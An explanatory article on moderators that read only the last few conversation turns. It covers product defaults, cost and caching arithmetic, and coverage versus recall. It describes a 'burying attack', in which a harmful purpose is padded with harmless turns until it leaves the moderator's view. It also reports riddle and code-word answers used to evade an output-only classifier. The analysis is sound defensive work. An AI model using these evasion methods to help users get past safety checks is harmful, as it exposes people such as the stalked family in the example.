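# Recent-turn windows in conversation moderation, and attacks that push context out of view

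## What a moderator with a recent-turn window sees

A moderator is a classifier or language model that scores conversations for harm. Companies run moderators alongside their AI assistants as a second check for harmful requests that the assistant would have answered. The target model is the assistant that the moderator protects.

The target model normally reads the whole conversation so far each time it answers, but many moderators read only the last *w* turns before a decision, called the recent-turn window. A turn is one message by the user or the assistant. A short window reduces the compute needed for moderation and the chance that old text triggers a false alarm. However, the moderator misses harm that can only be recognized by reading a recent message together with an earlier one outside the window.

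Researchers noticed well before today's assistants that earlier messages can change what a later one means. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is friendly unless it answers "Should I hurt myself?". They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that their classifiers would pass as safe. With single messages, the workers' average had fallen to 1.6 successes out of 5 by the third round. It rose to 2.89 when they could write a reply inside a conversation, even though the classifier had been trained for one more round. The workers could now write a reply that only hinted at something offensive and was clear from the earlier messages. Context also matters in chat between people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of messages on the gaming platform,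 names grooming as a case where whether a message is benign depends on the surrounding lines.

### When the moderator runs

OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* distinguishes input guardrails, which flag a message before it reaches the model, from output guardrails, which check the model's answer before it reaches the customer. Input checks don't have to delay the model, though. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software, one stage finishes before the model call, another runs in parallel with it, and the last checks the generated text.

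A system must also choose whether to hold back the answer until it is checked or show it as it is generated. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default setting that waits for every check to finish. The faster setting shows the text immediately, so prohibited material may appear briefly before a check stops it. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence while the target model writes the next, and showing the user only sentences that have passed. Checking after every token (a word or a piece of one) requires a great many calls and often means judging an incomplete phrase, while checking only the finished response is too late to interrupt it.

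A moderator that runs before the answer is written cannot use the answer as evidence. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) accept this loss deliberately in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, because once harmful text exists, someone may have copied it or a software agent may have acted on it. A moderator that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the user's message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got Anthropic's model to answer in riddles and code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that did not see the user's message. The replacement classifier scores the prompt, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, with the conversation in view. Paid testers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, and 13 in 695,000 against the older system. That is about half the rate, though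 a rate based on two vulnerabilities is uncertain.

Some moderation happens even later, after the interaction. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, use a language model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. This can expose a click farm, where each click on its own looks like ordinary website testing. It can lead to a warning or a ban, but it cannot take back an answer the user already has.

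### Why its input may be shorter

Some moderators see only a short window because their input size is limited. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* reads 512 tokens at a time, and the text service in Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* accepts 10,000 characters per request by default. In other cases, the short window looks more like an oversight than a design choice. An issue report for the website software Drupal, *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, describes two plugins that receive the full chat history but check only its final message.

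Cost is the more general reason, since a moderator has to run on everyone's conversations to find the few harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers must process trillions of tokens while limiting both computing overhead and enforcement against benign content. Cunningham and colleagues write that an earlier version was less practical to deploy because it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Checks also take time. In OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the median check takes about 1.5 seconds with gpt-4.1-mini and 7.4 seconds with gpt-5. Those are 2025 models, and the figures do not separate the effects of input length and model.

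More text can also raise or lower a classifier's accuracy. Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the preceding conversation and compared their F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Context raised the F1 of a BERT model, an early language model that can relate one message to another, from 59.0 to 66.4 when the input marked where the history ended and the last message began. Context lowered fastText's F1 from 37.1 to 23.6, because fastText averages the vectors of all the words it reads, which makes the extra text mostly noise.

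Even a capable model may suffer from dilution, a loss of accuracy when the harmful text in view is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* split its chats into 50-line blocks partly because language models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long input.

### One conversation, three inputs

Suppose that in turn 1 of a fifteen-turn conversation, a man writes that his former partner has taken their daughter and moved away to escape him. The assistant replies in turn 2. The next twelve turns are about a pasta recipe, a football result and a phone contract. In turn 15, he asks how to find out which school a child attends. The moderator runs before the target model answers.

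With a 1-turn window, the moderator sees only the question about the school. Grandparents and people filling in forms ask the same question, and nothing in it suggests a woman in hiding. A moderator strict enough to flag it would mostly flag harmless users, so making the moderator stricter is a poor substitute for including the missing turn.

A 5-turn window holds turns 11 to 15. The moderator now also sees the end of the small talk, such as the phone contract, but this gives it no more reason to flag the question.

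Full-history scoring gives every turn so far to the moderator, which can then read turn 1 alongside turn 15. A careful human reader would see at once that the school leads to the daughter and the daughter to her mother, but a given moderator might not. *TRACE* (2026) tries to make that connection more likely. After each reply, it gives Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, the full conversation and an instruction to consider how the user's requests are evolving and what they are building toward. Under that prompt, a message that looks benign alone counts as unsafe if the conversation is heading for harm.

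The span of a harmful conversation is the number of turns from the earliest one needed to recognise the harm to the one being judged, counting both. In the example, the span is 15, or 16 if the moderator waits for the answer and judges turn 16. Coverage is the share of harmful conversations whose span fits inside the window. If 70 out of 100 have a span of five turns or fewer, a 5-turn window has a coverage of 70%.

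The target model has all fifteen turns and may refuse without any help. If it answers, it can use what the man wrote in turn 1, which the moderator did not have when it judged his question.

In a burying attack, a user states a harmful purpose early, then adds harmless turns until that purpose leaves the moderator's window. This can work under certain conditions. A user may also drift into talking about recipes and later return to what was on his mind, without planning to hide anything. The last five turns can be word for word the same in both cases, so a moderator that reads only those five can't tell them apart.

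### The forms a window takes

A window of five can count turns, user messages, or complete exchanges. In the example, five turns reach back to turn 11, five user messages to turn 7, and five complete exchanges plus the new question to turn 5. Anyone comparing two systems has to check what each one counts.

When a window is limited by tokens, the number of turns it holds depends on message length, so long assistant replies leave room for fewer turns. A window can also have a time limit. Cisco's *Multi-turn context* describes a conversation buffer with a default lifetime of 30 minutes in addition to its turn limit. Under a time limit, even a short conversation can lose its beginning if the user takes a long enough break.

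Some moderators score only the user's messages. Sheta and colleagues drop every assistant turn before scoring, which shrinks the former-partner conversation from fifteen messages to eight. A window of the same number of messages then reaches further back, but the moderator can miss harmful content in the assistant's replies when the user's questions are bland.

Software that receives an overlong text also has to drop one end of it. Dropping the start produces a recent-turn window. If the software dropped the end instead, the moderator would keep the man's statement about his former partner but lose the question about the school, which is the message it was supposed to judge. A system may apply several cuts at once. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) keeps the most recent 24 turns, allows at most 256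 tokens from each, and leaves out the final assistant turn when it makes its decision. All fifteen turns of the example would fit within the 24-turn limit, but any text beyond the 256-token limit would still be missing, even from a recent message.

### Sliding scans

A recent-turn window differs from a sliding scan, which scores every window along a text, including the old parts, and usually keeps the highest score. Sheta and colleagues built a sliding scanner for user messages. It scores the window ending at each message and gives the conversation the score of its worst window, so one suspicious stretch anywhere is enough to flag the whole conversation.

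In the former-partner conversation, a 5-turn scan reads turns 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on up to 11 to 15. It reads every turn, but no window contains both the statement and the question. The scan would catch an openly harmful message in turn 1, but it misses the harm here, which comes from combining the two. Meta advises users of Prompt Guard to split long prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. This has the same limitation, since it misses a violation that is split between segments.

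By turn 15, a recent-turn moderator that runs on every turn will have read the same text as a scan, since turn 1 was once the newest message. If it had flagged turn 1 and the system had ended the conversation there, the outcome would match the scan's. The two differ when the system lets the conversation continue, because the scan's final score still includes its result for turn 1, while the recent-turn verdict on turn 15 uses only turns 11 to 15. A system can close part of that gap with a carried score, which is a risk value or flag that it keeps from earlier turns after their text has left the window. In the example, this would help only if turn 1 had raised some suspicion when it arrived, and the man had not yet asked for anything at that point.

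### Recall, false-positive rate and ROC-AUC

Suppose a tester has 50 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones. If the moderator flags 40 of the harmful ones, its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If it also flags 20 of the harmless ones, its false-positive rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

Both figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the system treats a conversation as harmful. For its jailbreak check, OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 reduces false positives but misses more attempts, while lowering it toward 0.6 catches subtler attempts but flags more harmless conversations.

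ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful conversation scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

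A moderator can have a good ROC-AUC and still be unusable. In OpenAI's benchmark, gpt-4.1-mini reaches 0.928, but its recall is zero when the false-positive rate is held at 1%. This is probably because more than 1% of the harmless conversations get its highest score, so any threshold that flags anything flags too many of them.

The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless conversations the tester picks. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold for a three-message scan using harmless conversations written by a language model, and the scan flagged 8.74% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.85% of harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats.

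## What product documentation shows about window lengths

Documented window lengths in moderation software range from one message to the whole conversation. Most of this software is meant for developers to build into their own products, so its documentation gives the default window. It doesn't show how many developers keep that default or, for example, how OpenAI moderates ChatGPT.

### Ten turns in OpenAI's and Cisco's software

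OpenAI's Guardrails is an open-source package of checks that developers install. Its jailbreak check uses a language model to judge whether the user is trying to manipulate the target model into dropping its safety rules. In the Python documentation of 17 January 2026, the check has a default window of 10 turns, which developers can reduce to as few as one or otherwise change, and the default is the same in the JavaScript documentation of 19 March 2026. OpenAI gives no reason for choosing 10 in either document.

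The documents also don't define a turn. A code change called *Multi-turn jailbreak detection* introduced the ten-turn history. Its worked example labels three user messages as turns 1, 2 and 3, with no replies between them, but its sample data alternates between user and assistant messages. In the former-partner conversation, a window of ten messages from both sides would miss the man's statement in turn 1, while a window of ten user messages would include it.

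Even then, this check might not flag the man in the example, because it looks for manipulation, not harm in general, and he isn't trying to override any rules. OpenAI uses a separate check for openly harmful requests that involve no trick.

OpenAI tested the jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The attacks came from three public collections, and one of these, Red Queen, supplied 14,000 of the 18,673 attacks in the pool. For the harmless half, OpenAI took single harmless prompts and had gpt-4.1 expand each into a five-turn dialogue. The results varied a lot with the model doing the checking:

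| Model | ROC-AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Median time | 95% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |

The default model is the fastest, but it can't catch the last few attacks without also flagging many harmless conversations. When it catches 90% of attacks, 96.8% of its flags are correct, but when it has to catch 95%, only 50% are correct, the same as if it flagged every conversation in this sample. Presumably the model gives its lowest score to more than 5% of the attacks and to many harmless conversations, so no threshold separates them.

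The larger models' near-perfect scores also deserve some caution, because the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different sources and a model could tell some of them apart by style. The highest-scoring model, gpt-4.1, also wrote the harmless dialogues. The harmless half contains no real conversations, and Sheta and colleagues' scan raised far more false alarms on real ones.

The benchmark can't show whether ten turns is a good choice, since OpenAI reports no results for any other window. The harmless dialogues also fit inside ten turns however one counts them, and later experiments raise the question of whether test conversations are long enough. According to *Multi-turn jailbreak detection*, OpenAI's testing tool normally analyses a whole conversation in one pass but can also go turn by turn. OpenAI doesn't say which mode it used for the benchmark. A turn-by-turn test is closer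 to live use, where the moderator gets several chances to catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

The documentation gives the time saved by shortening the moderator's output, but not by shortening its input. Leaving out the written explanation of each verdict cuts the median time by 40% on average, ranging from 18% to 67% depending on the model. A developer who finds the check too slow can therefore try that before cutting any conversation history.

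Cisco's DefenseClaw, security software for AI applications, also has a ten-turn limit. Here a turn is clearly one message, because the software stores each message in a buffer and trims the buffer to the latest ten. Besides the 30-minute lifetime, Cisco's documentation of 21 June 2026 gives a limit of 200 conversations at once. When the buffer needs room, it drops the oldest conversation, so a conversation on a busy server could lose its history because too many other people are talking.

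Cisco warns against assuming that DefenseClaw's moderator reads those ten messages together. In a table headed "What not to claim", it explains that the buffer is not a multi-turn detector and that users cannot set its length. The checks work on whatever text the software passes to them, and the buffer is a separate component. One of the buffer's functions counts phrases in the stored messages that look like prompt injection (text meant to give the model new instructions), but that count would be zero in the former-partner conversation.

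### Checking only the latest message

Amazon Bedrock is a service for running AI models from several companies. Its moderation component, also called Guardrails, is unrelated to OpenAI's package. Amazon's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that the guardrail checks every message in a request to Bedrock's chat interface by default. If a developer marks certain text for checking, the guardrail skips the rest, though a filter for banned words still searches it. Amazon suggests marking text as a way to check only the most recent message.

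Even the default leaves out what tools return to the target model, so anything the assistant looks up during the conversation reaches the model without passing this check. Developers can see part of what the guardrail misses, because its log can list how many characters it checked out of the total. In AWS's example, it checked 39 out of 72.

AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a post from March 2026, describes rechecking the whole conversation history on every turn as a common mistake. In its example, a chatbot must not discuss bananas. A customer asks whether the company sells bananas, and the guardrail blocks the question. The customer then asks to book a flight, but a guardrail that rechecks the history blocks this too, because the history still contains the banana question. The customer can't continue the conversation. AWS recommends checking only the latest user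 message or a few recent turns, which also saves time and money. It suggests starting with a single turn and adjusting the number, since some attacks span several turns.

The stuck customer is a real problem, and it is more likely when a moderator sees more history. But AWS's solution removes the old message only from the guardrail's view. In its sample code, the target model still receives the question about bananas as part of the history. That is harmless here, but if the first message had stated a harmful purpose, the guardrail would have blocked it once, and the target model would then have received it on every later turn with no moderator checking it.

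A contributor to Drupal reported much the same arrangement as a fault. The issue, in a copy of 13 May 2026, concerns two plugins, one that searches for text patterns and one that keeps a chat to permitted topics. In its example, a user asks something that a guardrail would normally catch, then sends a harmless follow-up. The plugins read only the follow-up and let it through. AWS wants that result. Which view is right depends on whether the first message was a slip that the customer wants to move past or information that changes the meaning of later messages, and a moderator that reads only the latest message does not have the context to distinguish the two.

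The contributor proposed checking each user message separately, through a new plugin or an optional setting. This would catch the first message in the example, but it would bring back the banana problem, since one forbidden message would count against every later one. The developers had not agreed on an approach when the contributor wrote the report.

Another way to help the stuck customer is to delete or replace the blocked message in the history, so that neither the guardrail nor the target model reads it again. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a setting for redacting blocked content. However, a moderator that later needs the redacted message as evidence can't read it. Redaction also doesn't remove a message that seemed harmless when it arrived.

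Strands also has an option to check only the latest user message, which was off by default in the copy of 15 April 2026. The stated reasons for using it are better performance and lower cost in multi-turn conversations. The option checks the last message the user wrote, even if something newer follows it. This matters for agents because a tool's output may come after the user's request, and a check of only the newest message would then miss the request.

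LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many AI services, has a similar option for Bedrock. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* notes that the option narrows the check on attachments in the same way as the check on text, so an image from an earlier message is also left out. Developers have to turn the option on, and LiteLLM labels it experimental. It is meant to reduce delay, cost, and unintended blocks caused by old system or developer messages. Those messages are instructions from whoever built the application, so a guardrail that checks them can block a customer because of text the customer never wrote.

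Bedrock's billing shows why cost is a recurring concern. In September 2026, AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* described a charge for checking the user's input and, if the input passes, another for checking the answer. If the guardrail blocks the input, the customer pays for that check but not for the target model. The charges depend on the amount of text and on how many kinds of check the developer has chosen. The customer therefore pays again on every turn for any history the guardrail still checks.

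The price per check has fallen, though. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units, AWS's billing unit, for each of two checks, one that filters harmful content and one that blocks topics the developer has banned. The content filter had cost five times as much. Prices vary by region. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* listed about €0.26 for the older version of the content filter in AWS's European cloud. A short window still saves money, but less than it did before the cut.

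Another Bedrock interface leaves the window entirely to the developer. AWS's *Concepts*, in a copy of 19 June 2026, states that a request can hold one message or a sequence of messages from a conversation. The interface returns scores and blocks nothing, so the developer also has to decide what to do with a high score. Two companies could use the service with completely different windows, and AWS's documentation would not show which window either one uses.

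### Limits in tokens and lines

Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a firmer limit than any of these, because its 512-token maximum is built into the model rather than set by the user. That is very roughly 400 English words, and a single long answer from an assistant can exceed it. Meta offers two versions with this limit, one with 86 million parameters and a smaller one with 22 million for English text and limited computing resources.

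The short input makes more sense given what the model detects. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model labels a prompt malicious only if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Such an attempt often takes only a sentence or two, so splitting a long text into segments, as Meta advises, will usually leave it whole in one of them.

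For the Roblox study, researchers split about 2 million chat messages into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines. They chose that length for their analysis, and Roblox's own moderation may use more or less context. Unlike OpenAI and Cisco with their ten turns, the researchers explained their choice. They wanted each block to be long enough to show who was answering whom and how people's intentions developed, but short enough for language models and human reviewers to handle.

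Many people share a Roblox chat, so a fifty-line block can hold less of any one conversation than a ten-turn window does. Brookhaven, one of the games in the study, allows 18 players on a server. If all of them talked equally, a block would contain fewer than three lines from each. One player's approach to another could easily run over several blocks, with other players' messages in between.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model run on their own machines, to find unsafe conversations. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* reports that, on 2,000 blocks they had labelled by hand, the model caught 71% of the unsafe ones, and only 31% of its flags were correct. It missed the rest despite having all the text the researchers had for each block. Some of that text was incomplete because they took it from video recordings, and their software recovered about 92% of the messages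 in a test. They tried only one block length, so their results can't show whether 20 lines or 200 would have worked better.

The researchers also concluded that Roblox's moderation filters isolated explicit terms but fails badly at harm that emerges over a conversation. Some users whose messages had been filtered then spread their meaning over several lines. These failures are consistent with a moderator that reads one message at a time, but one that reads plenty of context and judges it badly could also produce them. The researchers could see only the chat that players saw, with filtered words replaced by hash marks. In one case the filter had hidden a whole phrase, which suggested to them that it takes some context into account.

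### Defaults and running systems

Bedrock is the clearest example of a default that may not match actual use. Its chat interface checks every message in a conversation unless a developer changes the setting. AWS advises developers to change it, and Strands and LiteLLM both provide an option to do so. The documentation doesn't give the share of customers who have changed it, so the usual window on Bedrock could be a whole conversation or a single message. AWS also updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, so performance can change even when the window stays the same.

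The documentation has even less on how much harm a window misses. To work out its coverage, a company would need to know the spans of real harmful conversations, and none of these companies gives such figures for its product. OpenAI could learn something by running the same attacks from its own benchmark with windows of one, five and ten turns, but it would also need attacks spanning more than ten turns to find out what a ten-turn window misses.

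## The arithmetic of cost and coverage

A short window saves the most compute when conversations are long and the moderator has to process its input from scratch at every turn. If the moderator can reuse its earlier work, reading the full history can take less compute than reading the last five turns. How much harm the moderator catches with either option depends on coverage, how well it handles longer inputs, and whether anyone is trying to get around the window.

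### Tokens read over a conversation

Suppose a conversation has *T* turns of *L* tokens each, and the moderator runs at every turn. With full-history scoring, the moderator reads *L* tokens at turn 1, 2*L* at turn 2, and so on up to *TL* at the last turn. The numbers from 1 to *T* add up to *T*(*T* + 1)/2, so it reads *LT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens in total.

With a window of *w* turns, the input grows in the same way for the first *w* checks, which together process *Lw*(*w* + 1)/2 tokens. Each of the remaining *T* − *w* checks processes *wL* tokens, so the total is *L*[*w*(*w* + 1)/2 + (*T* − *w*)*w*].

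With 250 tokens per turn, the totals are:

| Input | 40 turns | 80 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1-turn window | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 5-turn window | 47,500 | 97,500 |
| 10-turn window | 88,750 | 188,750 |
| Full history | 205,000 | 810,000 |

In the 40-turn conversation, the 10-turn window cuts the total reading by 57% compared with full history. Doubling the conversation's length roughly doubles the total for any of the windows but nearly quadruples it for full history.

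Many conversations are much shorter than this. The benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* has a median of 8 turns and averages about 1,962 tokens per conversation, or roughly 210 per turn. If turns are equally long and the conversation is scored at every turn, a 5-turn window reduces the tokens processed in an 8-turn conversation by a sixth, while a 10-turn window saves nothing. A few long conversations can still account for much of the total. Under the same assumptions, scoring the benchmark's longest conversation, which has 102 turns, without a window would process about as many tokens as scoring 146 conversations of 8 turns.

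The same arithmetic applies to training. A moderator that has to recognise attacks at any stage needs examples of unfinished conversations, so Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, counts each successively longer opening stretch of a conversation as a separate training sample. For 779 conversations averaging 10.6 user messages, this came to 15.7 million tokens. Keeping only the user's messages, in one sample per conversation, reduced the total to 169,000 tokens.

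Kim's figures also show how unrealistic it can be to assume that turns are equal in length. In the test conversations, dropping the assistant's replies cut the input from 3,231 tokens to 173, because nearly all the text was in the replies. The same proportional cut would reduce the 205,000 tokens in the table to about 11,000, close to the total for a 1-turn window, while keeping every user message. However, the moderator would miss anything harmful in the replies. The shorter input also had mixed effects on recall, which rose from 55% to 94% for the best version of one moderator but fell from 75% to under 25% for another.

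A moderator reads its own instructions at every check, which reduces the window's advantage. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, the total rises from 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for a 1-turn window and from 205,000 to 245,000 for full history. Full history then takes about 5 times as much reading as the 1-turn window, down from about 20 times.

### The quadratic cost of attention

Counting tokens understates the extra work in a long input. Most current moderation models are transformers, which relate tokens in a step called attention. If the model compares every token with every other, doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. In an example from *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers*, 24 turns of 256 tokens make 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million pairs in each layer of the model.

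The detector in that paper avoids most of these comparisons by processing each turn separately. For 24 turns, it compares about 1.6 million pairs per layer, one twenty-fourth as many as it would if it processed them together. A second, smaller component then compares one summary per turn and can look back at individual words.

At turn 40 of the earlier example, a full-history moderator processes 10,000 tokens and makes 100 million comparisons per layer. A 10-turn window holds 2,500 tokens and needs 6.25 million comparisons per layer. Over the whole conversation, the full-history moderator makes 6.5 times as many comparisons as one with a 10-turn window, though it processes only 2.3 times as many tokens.

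The actual difference in computing cost lies between those two figures because a transformer also does a fixed amount of work on each token. For a large model reading a few thousand tokens, this fixed work is usually the larger part, so the ratio will be closer to 2.3. Some models also limit part of their attention to nearby text. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext* that this makes the cost grow more nearly in proportion to length, but also makes the model less able to take the whole text into account.

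### Prefix caching

These totals assume that the moderator processes its entire input from scratch each time, which is often unnecessary. In many language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding a turn at the end doesn't change the results already computed for earlier turns. Prefix caching stores those results and reuses them when a later input starts with the same tokens.

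With full-history scoring, each input is the previous one plus a new turn, so the moderator can reuse almost all of its earlier computation. A moving window prevents this once it starts dropping turns. At turn 10, a 10-turn window starts with turn 1, and at turn 11 it starts with turn 2. The two inputs share nine turns, but because they begin differently, the moderator can't reuse the computation it stored for those turns.

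vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the documentation for a widely used open-source program that runs language models, explains why shared text isn't enough. vLLM divides the input into blocks and identifies each block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. Once an early token changes, every later block counts as new. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, likewise tells developers that a single different token invalidates the cache from that point on.

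OpenAI's documentation describes the moving-window problem for an assistant's memory. When a voice conversation gets too long for the model, the software drops the oldest messages. OpenAI warns that if this happens on every turn, very little of the input will come from the cache. The same cache-matching rule would affect a moderator with a moving window.

According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, most cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price on its recent models, and a twentieth on some. Storing new text for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, and an input must have at least 1,024 tokens to be cached. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also lists a standard rate of a tenth for reading cached text, and a fortieth for two of its models.

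At OpenAI's standard rates, the 40-turn conversation costs as much as this many uncached tokens:

| Input | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1-turn window | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5-turn window | 47,500 | 47,500 |
| 10-turn window | 88,750 | about 81,500 |
| Full history | 205,000 | about 34,250 |

With caching, full history costs less than a 5-turn window, because the developer pays 1.25 times the normal price for each new turn but only a tenth of the normal price for everything older. The 1-turn window is still the cheapest, though it never reaches the 1,024 tokens needed for caching. Caching lowers the cost of the 10-turn window only while the window is filling up. The 10-turn figure assumes that the developer stops paying to store text once the window starts moving. With automatic storage left on, the total would be about 100,000, because the developer would pay extra at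 every turn to store text that the next input can't reuse.

For voice conversations, OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* suggests removing 20% of the input at once instead of a little on every turn. A moderator could similarly let its input grow to 20 turns, cut it back to the latest 10, and let it grow again, so that it would always include at least the latest 10 turns. In the example, this would cost about 31,450 tokens, which is well under half the price of a strict 10-turn window but only about 8% less than full history.

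Several conditions have to hold for full history to be this cheap:

- The moderator must use one-directional attention. MTEB's *vLLM Wrapper*, a guide to running models on a text benchmark, lists prefix caching for these models but not for models like BERT, in which earlier words also take account of later ones. For a BERT-type moderator, a new turn changes the work on the whole input, so the window keeps its full advantage.
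- The next turn must arrive before the cache expires. If a user comes back after a long break, the moderator may have to process the whole conversation again. OpenAI offers storage for 12 hours at 2.5 times the normal input price, which would raise the full-history total to about 46,750, almost the same as an uncached 5-turn window.
- The developer must add new turns without changing how the old ones are laid out. OpenAI's automatic mode can't reuse a conversation that the developer pastes into a single, growing message, unless the developer marks where the reusable part ends. Sending each turn as a separate message avoids this.

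A company that runs its own moderator also needs memory for the stored work. vLLM removes the least recently used blocks when it needs space, so a busy server may discard a conversation's history before its next turn. The moderator then has to process that history again, even though it could have reused the stored work.

Caching saves less time than money on inputs of this size. In tests for OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, it shortened the wait for the first word of output by 7% for inputs of 1,024 tokens and by 67% for inputs of more than 150,000. The longest input in the 40-turn example has 10,000 tokens, so the reduction would probably be closer to 7% than to 67%.

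When a moderator can use a cache, each new turn still has to attend to all the older text, but the older turns don't have to attend to each other again. In the 40-turn example, this takes about 51 million comparisons per layer over the whole conversation, compared with 1.38 billion without caching and 212 million for an uncached 10-turn window. Albrethsen and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for such a moderator when they call repeated reading of the transcript "fundamentally unscalable for real-time applications" because attention computation grows quadratically with length. Their objection is stronger when the cache is unavailable or the conversation is extremely long.

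### From coverage to recall

To catch a harmful conversation, the moderator needs to have the relevant turns in its input and then recognise the harm. Coverage measures how often the first condition holds. Sensitivity, as used here, is the share of those covered conversations that the moderator flags. If the moderator never flags a harmful conversation when part of its span is missing, then:

recall = coverage × sensitivity

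A longer window can only increase coverage, but it may reduce sensitivity through dilution. The following figures are invented to show how the two effects combine:

| Input | Coverage | Sensitivity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-turn window | 60% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 3-turn window | 80% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 10-turn window | 92% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Full history | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 10-turn window has higher recall than both shorter windows and full history. Going from 3 turns to 10 increases coverage by a relative 15% and reduces sensitivity by about 5%, so recall rises. Going from 10 turns to full history increases coverage by about 9% but reduces sensitivity by about 11%, so recall falls slightly. If sensitivity on the full history were 0.78 instead of 0.75, full history would have the highest recall.

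The 10-turn window catches about two more conversations in every hundred than full history does. Testing each option on a separate set of 1,000 harmful conversations would not reliably detect a difference that small, though running both on the same conversations would help. At the cached prices above, the 10-turn window would also cost more than twice as much as full history, so an operator might reasonably choose full history and miss those two conversations.

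Sensitivity can fall with a longer window even when the longer input hasn't made the moderator worse. Out of 100 harmful conversations, the 3-turn window covers 80, and the moderator catches about 70 of them. The 10-turn window covers another 12, which may be harder to catch because their evidence is more spread out. If the moderator still catches the first 70 and finds 7 of the new 12, its sensitivity falls to 0.84 without any dilution.

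The drop in recall from 77 to 75 with full history needs a different explanation. Full history covers another 8 conversations, but even if the moderator missed all of them, recall would stay at 77 as long as it still caught everything it caught before. It must therefore have missed at least two conversations that it caught with the shorter input. A middle length can have higher recall than full history only if the extra text makes the moderator miss harm it would otherwise catch. Testers can check for this by comparing the moderator's results on the same conversations with both inputs.

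The comparison also needs the same false-positive rate for every window. Otherwise, the effect of a lower threshold could look like a benefit of the window length.

Some harmful conversations end with a message that is openly harmful by itself, so the assumption that a partial view never suffices is too strict. Suppose the moderator flags 20% of the conversations whose span doesn't fit in the window. Recall then becomes 0.62 for the 1-turn window, 0.74 for 3 turns and 0.79 for 10, while full history stays at 0.75. The 1-turn window gains the most because it has the most uncovered conversations. But this gain doesn't help with the man asking about a child's school, since his question looks harmless without his earlier statement.

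The formula also assumes one decision per conversation, but a live moderator may check the conversation at every turn. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless conversation, 33% of harmless 40-turn conversations would have at least one false alarm. The real figure would usually be lower, because successive checks read much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a threshold chosen for one check per conversation may cause far too many false alarms when the check is run 40 times.

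### When an opponent chooses the span

Coverage of 92% is an average over one collection of harmful conversations. It predicts future coverage only if future conversations have similar spans. That is reasonable to assume for people who aren't thinking about the moderator, such as a user who mentions something worrying and returns to it a few turns later.

Existing test sets can make the average look better than it would be elsewhere. Red Queen supplied most of the attack pool for OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark, and *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* describes the Red Queen attacks as all five turns long. A 10-turn window would cover every one of them, whether a turn means one message or a full exchange, so high recall on them doesn't show how well the window would catch attacks with longer spans.

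Albrethsen and colleagues used a more varied set of 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, with a median of 7 turns and a maximum of 49. A window of 7 of their turns would cover at least half of the set, because at least half of the conversations are no longer than that. The true coverage could be much higher, since the evidence in a long conversation may all be close to the end. Measuring it would require marking the earliest turn needed to recognise the harm in each conversation.

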